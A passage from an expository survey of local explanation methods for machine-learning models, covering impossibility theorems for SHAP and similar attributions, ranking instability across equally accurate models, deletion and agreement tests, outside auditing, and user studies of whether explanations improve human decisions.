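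A company can't refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to try other values in the model and to learn whether equally good models disagree about them. The judgment doesn't settle either point.

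## What can be proved from an explanation

An explanation describes one prediction, but people mostly use it to draw conclusions about other inputs. For example, a refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor wants to know whether a different postcode would change the prediction. For complex models, such conclusions usually don't follow logically from the explanation unless the reader also knows something about the model that the explanation leaves out.

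### Attributions and behaviour near an input

For example, with marginal replacement, debt and postcode each get a SHAP value of 0.15 in both the both-needed and either-enough models. But switching the approved applicant to high debt lowers the score by 0.6 in the both-needed model and leaves it unchanged in the either-enough model. Suppose an auditor knows that the lender uses one of these models but sees only the SHAP values. Because the values are the same, an auditor following any rule for interpreting them will name the both-needed model with the same probability q, whichever model is in use. The auditor is therefore right with probability q if the lender uses the both-needed model and 1 − q if it uses the either-enough model. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the auditor tossed a coin.

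Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complex models with continuous features have the same problem. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, as before: the attributions add up to the whole gap from the baseline's average output, f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

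SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. LIME and plain slopes don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but have not proved one.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its current value. After seeing the attributions, the user chooses between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income and that it falls. The user can choose by any rule, including one that involves chance. Under each hypothesis, the probability of choosing correctly depends on the model. The lowest probabilities under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, so no rule beats a coin toss in the worst case.

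The theorem assumes that the feature has a continuous range of values and that the baseline includes some values more than δ away from the explained one. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as either hypothesis describes near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. The loan features are yes/no, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values.

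The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The attribution therefore depends on outputs far from x. Suppose half of the baseline applicants earn $30,000 and half earn $70,000, and the explained applicant earns $50,000. Two models give the following scores and are linear between the listed incomes.

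| Income | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rises near $50,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model that falls near $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both models average 0.3 over the baseline and give the applicant 0.5, so income gets an attribution of 0.2 in both. But a raise to $60,000 increases the score in one model and reduces it in the other. The attribution can also change while the behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If the rising model's score at $30,000 were 0.4 instead of 0, income would get an attribution of 0. Adjusting scores at incomes far from the applicant's can combine any local behaviour with any attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with several features by allowing the same construction for each feature separately.

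As with SHAP, we therefore cannot infer the direction of a feature's effect from a positive value, or the absence of an effect from a value of zero, when using any method with these two properties. Researchers do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), who studied eligibility criteria for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

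### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including one on credit approval, and three were image collections. The ten networks for each dataset differed only in their random seeds and had similar accuracy.

For 20 test examples, the researchers moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. From these outputs, they determined whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different cut-offs.

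Answers based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but not all. No method did well on the images. Results were similar for changes from 1% to 50% of the range.

This is good evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of changing a feature within such a range. It doesn't show that the SHAP values were wrong as measures of contribution, because both questions were about sensitivity. The image tests also treated single pixels as features, whereas people reading a heatmap usually care about whole regions. LIME's better results may not carry over to its standard software, because these tests sampled close to the explained case and the software uses a much wider neighbourhood.

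The problem also arises with simple models, such as functions of the form ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 1/2 and 1, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope there for about 28 to 31% of these functions. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a similar result for higher powers of x.

### Querying the model directly

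An auditor with black-box access can test the model's behaviour directly instead of inferring it from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test of whether an output responds to a group of features, such as ten pixels that contain a watermark. The auditor raises these features by random amounts of up to δ, runs the model, and repeats this n times. A model that ignores the pixels would give the same output every time, so any change shows that the model uses them.

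The chance of missing a real effect depends on the model's steepness L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the inputs. If the output changes by ε at some point, it must also change, by a smaller amount, throughout a cube of width 2ε/L around that point. With p features, a random query lands in the cube with probability (2ε/(Lδ))^p. All n queries miss it with probability

(1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)ⁿ.

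In the watermark example, L is 1, the 10 features change by up to 5%, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of 1%. Each query then succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of such effects, and their formula gives about 22,000. Testing one feature would take five queries, and testing 20 would take more than 200 million. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features for any black-box test.

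The formula underestimates the number of queries needed when part of the cube lies outside the tested range. If the output changes only when all ten pixels are close to their upper limits, most of the cube lies outside that range, and the same calculation gives more than 20 million queries. An auditor can partly guard against this by testing the extreme values as well.

Even so, direct queries compare well with SHAP for a narrow question. The KernelSHAP explanation described earlier takes 200,000 predictions, ten times as many as the watermark test, and doesn't answer the auditor's question.

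### What an explanation rules out

The impossibility theorem concerns questions about one feature, or a group of features, near one input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether a reader can draw any certain conclusion at all about a model's other predictions. Their definition has four steps:

1. The reader starts with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits.
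2. The explained prediction rules out every function that gives a different output for that input.
3. The explanation rules out every function for which it would be incorrect.
4. The reader draws a random sample of other inputs and lists all the combinations of outputs that the remaining functions could produce for the sample.

The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which step 3 makes this list shorter.

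An explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. The slope of a decision tree's score is an example. The score is flat almost everywhere, so its slope at the explained input is nearly always zero. A zero slope rules out trees that split exactly at that input, but moving such a split very slightly produces a tree that the zero slope doesn't rule out and that has the same outputs for the whole sample.

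The result also depends on which inputs the sample can include. All four loan models give the applicant 0.9, and the marginal SHAP values of the debt-only model rule out the other three. This is informative if the sample can include any of the eight possible inputs, but not if it includes only real applicants, because all four models make the same predictions for them. Günther and colleagues prove a continuous version of this for two features that are always equal in the data. If a model is constant on each cell of a grid and has an average output of zero, its marginal SHAP values give no information about its predictions on real cases beyond the explained prediction.

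SHAP values for a decision tree, even exact ones, are informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth and uninformative otherwise. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. When features are continuous, a randomly drawn applicant almost never has exactly the same income or debt as the applicant being explained. A very deep tree can therefore put each sampled applicant in a tiny box and give that box any score without changing the SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2^K boxes, so it cannot give each applicant a separate box once the sample has more than 2^K applicants.

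SHAP values can describe a model perfectly and still give no information about how its output would change if a feature changed slightly. If a model is a sum of one-feature curves, each marginal SHAP value is exactly the curve's height at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. But if the curves can jump anywhere, the height at an income of $50,000 gives no information about the height at $50,001.

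The table shows the results for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP values | Trees of unlimited depth, and sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions of limited steepness, if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
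| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |
| Slopes | Differentiable functions, even of limited steepness | Functions whose slopes are limited and can't change too quickly |

An anchor with 95% precision allows 5% of the inputs it covers to get the other decision. Any finite sample of those inputs can fall within that 5%, since individual points have zero volume. A perfect anchor fixes the decision for the whole region it covers, but a random sample can't prove that an anchor is perfect.

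A counterfactual normally shows the decision for only one other input. If it is the closest possible counterfactual, every input closer to the original must get the original decision. Suppose someone who earns £30,000 is refused, and the closest counterfactual is approval at £45,000. The same person would also be refused at £44,000, but nothing guarantees approval at £46,000, which is what an applicant would want to know. Programs look for counterfactuals by trial and error and don't prove that they have found the closest one.

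Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of explained predictions, provided the anchors don't overlap. A flexible enough model can satisfy each explanation by adjusting its outputs in a very small part of the input space.

Being informative is also a low standard. A model that adds up 100 six-level trees is equivalent to a single tree with at most 600 levels. Its SHAP values therefore count as informative for trees within that limit, but the limit has no practical use because such a tree could have 2⁶⁰⁰ boxes. Günther and colleagues accordingly treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

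### Equally good models that rank features differently

Both of these papers consider the explanation of one fixed model. But a lender that retrains its model on the same data may get a different one that is just as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features can't have all of the following properties if equally good models disagree about the order:

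- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

(Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the whole gap.)

The debt-only and postcode-only models show why. With marginal replacement, debt gets 0.3 and postcode gets 0 in the debt-only model, and these values are swapped in the postcode-only model. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say debt. If the ranking is stable, debt also comes first for the postcode-only model, but a faithful ranking of that model would put postcode first.

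The proof assumes only that such a pair of models exists, and Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer. They state the theorem for global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, but the same reasoning works for a single prediction, as the loan applicant example shows. They also argue that rankings for single predictions are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over many cases removes some variation. That argument requires further assumptions, including that averaging doesn't reduce the difference between the two features.

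Opposite rankings are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and compared the models' SHAP rankings. For 37% of the 435 feature pairs, the order differed in more than a tenth of the comparisons. Some of this variation came from using different test patients for each model. When every model used the same test set, the share of such pairs fell to 23%.

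Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Worst perimeter and worst area, two measurements of tumour size, had a correlation of 0.98 and were about equally important. Their order differed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, the order differed in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important.

It is less clear how much two features' true effects must differ for their ranking to be stable. Caraker and colleagues ran two simulations at a correlation of 0.9. For the same difference in true effects, the order changed in 48% of comparisons in one simulation and in none in the other.

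Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This gives up completeness for stability. Conditional SHAP also produces a tie between debt and postcode in all four loan models. For the two measurements of tumour size, the order still differed in 30% of comparisons after averaging 25 models. With 50 models the figure was zero, but this is weak evidence, because only 50 models existed and every group of 50 would therefore be identical. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

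The theorem undermines individual explanations less than its title suggests. It defines stability as using one ranking for every model, which is an odd requirement for an explanation of the model a lender uses. If the lender uses the postcode-only model, a ranking with postcode first is correct, even if retraining would have produced a different model.

The result matters more when people treat a ranking as a fact about the data or the world. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. US law requires the lender to tell refused applicants the main reasons. Depending on the random seed used in training, the refusal letter might say that the applicant's income was too low or that their debt-to-income ratio was too high. Either letter could accurately describe the model behind it, but an applicant could reasonably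 object to being given a reason that depended on the seed.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

A defender of explanation methods can argue that we learn little about trained models from worst-case theorems. In the worst case, a decision tree has a separate tiny box around every applicant in the sample, which no sensible learning algorithm would aim to build. The experiments on tables give this argument some support. The networks' slopes predicted the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range, which would have been impossible if the networks had been as erratic as the theory allows.

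The reply is much weaker for SHAP. Each of the two income models in the earlier table consists of a few straight lines, so neither is erratic. It is also common for a score to change direction as a feature rises. For example, a health risk may fall and then rise with weight, because it is high for people who are very thin or very heavy. SHAP's results were also close to guessing on networks trained in the normal way.

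Some trained models are erratic near individual inputs. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose decision reverts to the original very close to the counterfactual. The German credit tree described earlier refused a loan slightly smaller than one it would have approved.

A stronger objection to Günther and colleagues' results is that they require certainty. Someone who thinks smooth models are more likely than jagged ones could reasonably change their expectations after seeing an explanation, even if it rules nothing out. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, and they agree that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. A developer who follows a wrong lead loses an hour or so. Relying on such an explanation is harder to justify in court, where the person affected may have no way to check it.

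### Knowledge that restores the guarantees

Knowing the form of the model helps most. If it is linear, slopes and attributions recover each feature's effect exactly. If it is a sum of one-feature curves, the reader can look at the curves directly. For trees, a small limit on depth helps.

For other models, the reader needs to know how quickly the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that slopes reliably show whether the output responds to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood, but also that slopes are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. The two results are compatible because the required size of the neighbourhood depends on the model, so a reader who doesn't know the model can't tell how small it has to be. A reader who knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change can work out a small enough size.

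Limiting a model's steepness isn't enough to make SHAP reliable. The impossibility theorem still holds under such a limit, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models of limited steepness whose SHAP values are misleading.

For counterfactuals, a limit on how steeply the model's score can change can be enough to prove that nearby inputs get the same decision. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.5, and an applicant's counterfactual is an income of £45,000, which scores 0.6. If the score can change by at most 0.02 per £1,000, it stays above 0.5 for every income between £40,000 and £50,000, so any of these incomes would have led to approval, provided nothing else changed.

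When the inputs are continuous, an auditor with only black-box access can't prove a limit on how steeply the model's output changes, because the model could behave differently between the points queried, however many there are. The limit has to come from the lender or from someone who can examine the model's internals. This supports part of Rudin's case for interpretable models, although a complex model with a proven limit could also suffice.

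## Testing whether explanations are correct and useful

The theorems show what can go wrong when people interpret explanations, but not how often it does. Researchers investigate this by testing either whether an explanation is faithful to the model or whether it helps a person do something, such as choose the better of two models. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, an exact list of 5,050 interaction values is faithful, but hardly anyone could use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that computer scientists mostly test faithfulness and seldom run user studies, partly because of the cost.

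### Planted features

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model's prediction, so researchers often build models whose correct explanations they know. LIME's recall test did this by limiting simple models to ten words. Researchers also plant a feature in the training data and check whether it appears in the explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to a collection of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so models that relied on it did worse there. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least five percentage points apart on the test data. A program simulated a user by treating every planted feature that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy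 and choosing the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. It chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the simpler method that removes words one at a time. However, the program could always recognise the planted features, and a person might not.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted features in images. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group and trained networks to estimate bone age. They also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

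High accuracy alone wouldn't prove that a network used the tag. So Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups, and counted how many switched to the tagged group. They treated the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the planted feature. The table shows the average similarity for the bone-age networks, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

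| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag | Network relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. None of them reliably identified the blur. All four use the network's gradients, so these figures don't apply directly to LIME or SHAP. In principle, a method that covers the tag and measures the change in output should produce fewer false positives, because covering something the network doesn't use changes the output little.

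Planted features also tend to be simple and strong. SHAP with marginal replacement would pass a test that used only the debt-only and postcode-only models, even though it can't distinguish the both-needed model from the either-enough model.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test works on any model, even when no one knows in advance which features matter. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the score falls. The further it falls, the better the ranking. A complementary test removes the lowest-ranked features, which should barely change the score.

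Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, combine the two tests in one number:

EPC = (k/100) · (P_bottom − P_top) / P.

Here P is the model's original performance, P_bottom is its performance after the tester deletes the lowest-ranked k% of features, and P_top is its performance after the tester deletes all the others instead. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but only 88% of the time after the bottom 80% of features are deleted and 55% after the top 20% are deleted instead. The coefficient is then 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.55)/0.90, or about 0.29. The factor k/100 raises the coefficient for explanations that need only a few features to preserve the model's performance.

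Integrated gradients did best overall on this measure. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also found that explanations with higher scores agreed more closely with human judgements, such as lists of positive and negative words and the regions that people had marked in photos. This agreement is weak evidence that the measure tests faithfulness. In a photo of a wolf, people would mark the wolf, but a faithful explanation of the classifier that relied on snow would highlight the snow.

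Deletion tests, like the explanations they evaluate, depend on the choice of replacement values. Consider two rankings for the debt-only model, a correct one that puts debt first and a wrong one that puts postcode first. If deleting a feature means setting it to 0, deleting debt lowers the approved applicant's score by 0.6 and deleting postcode has no effect, so the correct ranking does better on the test. But this result depends on feature combinations that no real applicant has. If the replacement values come only from real applicants who match on the remaining features, deleting either debt or postcode alone changes nothing. Deleting both lowers the score by the same amount in either order, so the two rankings do equally well.

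Interactions between features can make deletion tests misleading even with a fixed baseline. In the either-enough model, deleting only debt or only postcode has no effect, while deleting only income lowers the score by 0.2. A test that stops after one deletion therefore favours a ranking with income first, although income never changes a decision. A second deletion corrects this, because deleting debt and postcode leaves a score of 0.3, while deleting income and debt leaves 0.7.

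In images, a black or grey patch can lower the model's score simply because the patch looks strange. Oliva and Lago-Fernández report that blurring reduces this problem. If an explanation method and a deletion test both use grey patches, they may share the same errors, so a good result is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. According to Baer and colleagues, different versions of the test can give conflicting results, and results can vary with the predicted class.

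Some researchers instead retrain the model without the top-ranked features, to avoid testing it on partly erased inputs. But this tests a new model, not the one being explained. In the loan data, a model retrained without debt could use postcode instead and be just as accurate, which would make debt look irrelevant even if the original model used only debt.

### Agreement between methods

Another common check is to explain the same prediction with several methods and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it made no sense to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They cared about which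 features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position and with the same sign |
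| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orderings of a chosen set of features |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from a chosen set that both put in the same order |

For the either-enough loan model, LIME with a kernel width of 0.75 gives income 0.2 and debt and postcode 0.09 each. SHAP with a baseline of all zeros gives income 0.2 and debt and postcode 0.3 each. LIME ranks income first and SHAP ranks it last, so feature agreement for the top feature is zero. Pairwise rank agreement is 1/3, because the methods agree on only one of the three pairs, ranking debt and postcode equal. Neither method has made a mistake, because LIME mostly measured the effect of changes close to the application, while SHAP divided the whole difference between the model's output for the application and its output for the baseline.

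Krishna and colleagues compared explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photos when both used the same large patches as features, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared on individual pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

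*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME partly disagreed about which features mattered most overall to a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but they ordered 8 of the 28 pairs of these shared features differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned their home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

A method can also give different explanations of the same prediction each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network. The top-ranked feature stayed the same about 96 to 97% of the time on two datasets but only 70% of the time on a third, GMSC. A better way of choosing the background records raised the GMSC figure to 80%. Some disagreement between methods may therefore be sampling error. Sampling error probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement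 Krishna and colleagues found, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between two explanation methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, the same rule for replacing features and the same distribution of changed inputs. Otherwise they measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

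Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are adequate either. LIME with equal weights and Shapley values with a baseline of all zeros agree perfectly on all four loan models, but neither method distinguishes the both-needed model from the either-enough model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal in training the model itself. If a model was trained this way, agreement is even weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

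### How practitioners settle disagreements

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68% of answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option, but the gradient times input method only 7% of the time.

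Participants' most common reasons for choosing one explanation over another were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky, because an explanation that correctly shows the model relying on a spurious feature will often look wrong.

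Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The group is small, but its answers suggest that practitioners don't have an accepted procedure.

### Checking explanations from outside

The people who most need to check an explanation often get it from the company that made the decision. Whoever supplies a model can make its explanations look harmless. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an outside auditor would need in order to check whether a company's explanations match its decisions.

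An auditor can treat an explanation as a region around an applicant and a simple rule meant to imitate the model there. For an anchor, the rule is that everyone in the region gets the same decision. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, but can't choose inputs to test. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in its region for whom the rule's decision differs from the model's. The auditor wants to know how often this loss exceeds a limit such as 10%.

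To estimate the loss, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside the region. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with too few cases, any auditing procedure can have at least a one-in-three chance of producing a seriously wrong estimate. They also give a procedure that works when the regions are large enough.

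With many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one artificial example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, an explanation that uses a ball-shaped region and a straight boundary either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion, so an auditor would need more applicants than any lender has to test such an explanation.

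Anchors on small tables are easier to audit. In the loan example, the rule "D = 1" covers half of the real applicants, so a few hundred cases are enough to estimate its precision well. But the rule would pass this audit even if the lender used the postcode-only model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore describe a successful audit as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's result doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation has no clear region or local rule to check. It also doesn't apply to auditors who can send their own inputs to the model, since they can test points in regions that no real applicant falls into. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing these explanations requires a third party with more access to the model.

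### Whether more correct explanations help people more

Developers who make an explanation method more faithful usually assume that people will then understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment with 200 people, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Participants saw graphs of artificial data over time and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Each graph had highlighting that was meant to show the part the AI had used. The researchers knew which part this was, so they could set its overlap with the highlighting at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one of these levels, in 20 practice graphs followed by 20 test graphs without feedback.

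People predicted the AI's choices less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so small gains on a faithfulness test may make no difference to users. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the AI's choices accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it used. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so user satisfaction is not good evidence that an explanation works.

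The artificial graphs prevented participants from using prior knowledge, so it could not distort the comparison between levels. But in practice people often have such knowledge, and a loan officer who sees an unexpected feature can at least ask whether it makes sense.

### Choosing and improving a classifier

The 2016 newsgroups studies worked because participants had prior knowledge of the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the basics of religion but weren't experts in machine learning. In the first study, workers saw explanations from the original and cleaned classifiers side by side, then chose between the classifiers. Each of the four conditions had 100 workers and paired one of two explanation methods (LIME or one-at-a-time removal) with one of two ways of choosing posts (at random or by submodular pick).

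Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions, and best with LIME and submodular pick. Most said they decided by noticing that one classifier used more meaningful words.

In the second study, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by deleting words they thought wouldn't generalise. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, then showed each new version to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers after the second round and 250 after the third. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work. Workers also agreed well on which words to delete. With submodular pick, at least half of them chose 174 of the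 roughly 200 deleted words.

These are impressive results for people with no training. But every worker in both studies saw explanations, so the studies can't show how much better they did than people who saw only predictions. The second study would have been fairer if some workers had been given a plain list of common words from the posts instead. Many of those workers might have deleted the same words, since "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

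### Explanations compared with predictions alone

Studies with a predictions-only group are less encouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw a neutral or persuasive explanation written by a language model. The explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

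The explanations made people rely on the AI more, and they raised reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones. People who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones, so they already had some sense of when the AI was wrong. People who saw persuasive explanations also took longer to decide, and fewer of them outperformed the AI. A fluent paragraph may persuade people more than a bar chart does, so LIME and SHAP might be less harmful in this respect. But the paper also cites a meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often led to no better decisions than predictions alone.

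When explanations help people, they may do so for reasons other than the information they contain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. LIME heatmaps improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or follow a fairly accurate AI more often. A study that compares LIME only with no explanation can't rule this out, so it also needs a group that sees random explanations.

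Medical studies give mixed results. According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they should. But some explanations led clinicians to accept incorrect recommendations, and individual clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

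Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested whether attributions improve written explanations of forecasts. They had language models write 660 explanations of a household's predicted electricity use, some with SHAP or LIME values and some without. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score across four criteria, including accuracy and helpfulness, was 4.28 with either method and 4.24 with neither. The only significant gain was in relevance to experts, from 3.78 to about 3.95. Language models did the scoring, so this is weak evidence about human readers.

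### Confirming a suspected feature and discovering an unsuspected one

Explanations would be most valuable if they revealed problems that nobody had thought of. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they do with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted feature. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious features.

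Participants saw either predictions alone or an explanation from one of three methods. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
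|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV explanations clearly rejected the flawed classifiers. The medians are slightly less negative than the paper's conclusion. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed classifiers a median rating one point lower than the sound ones, while those who saw only predictions gave both the same median rating. But a rating of 3 indicates doubt, which wouldn't necessarily stop someone from using the classifier. All three methods use the model's internals, so the study is only indirect evidence about LIME and SHAP.

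Confirming a suspected problem is much easier than discovering a new one. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can choose an X-ray with the tag and explain the prediction for the age group that the tag indicates. Without that suspicion, they would have to come across such an X-ray by chance, and a random sample can easily miss a rare tag. They would then have to notice that the explanation highlights the tag, realise that the tag shouldn't matter and rule out a false alarm.

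Some features are hard to recognise even when the explanation highlights the right place. For example, a heatmap that highlights a blurred background doesn't show whether the network used the blur or something in the background. LIME may have another problem because it splits images into patches before explaining them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic splitting as part of another method, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

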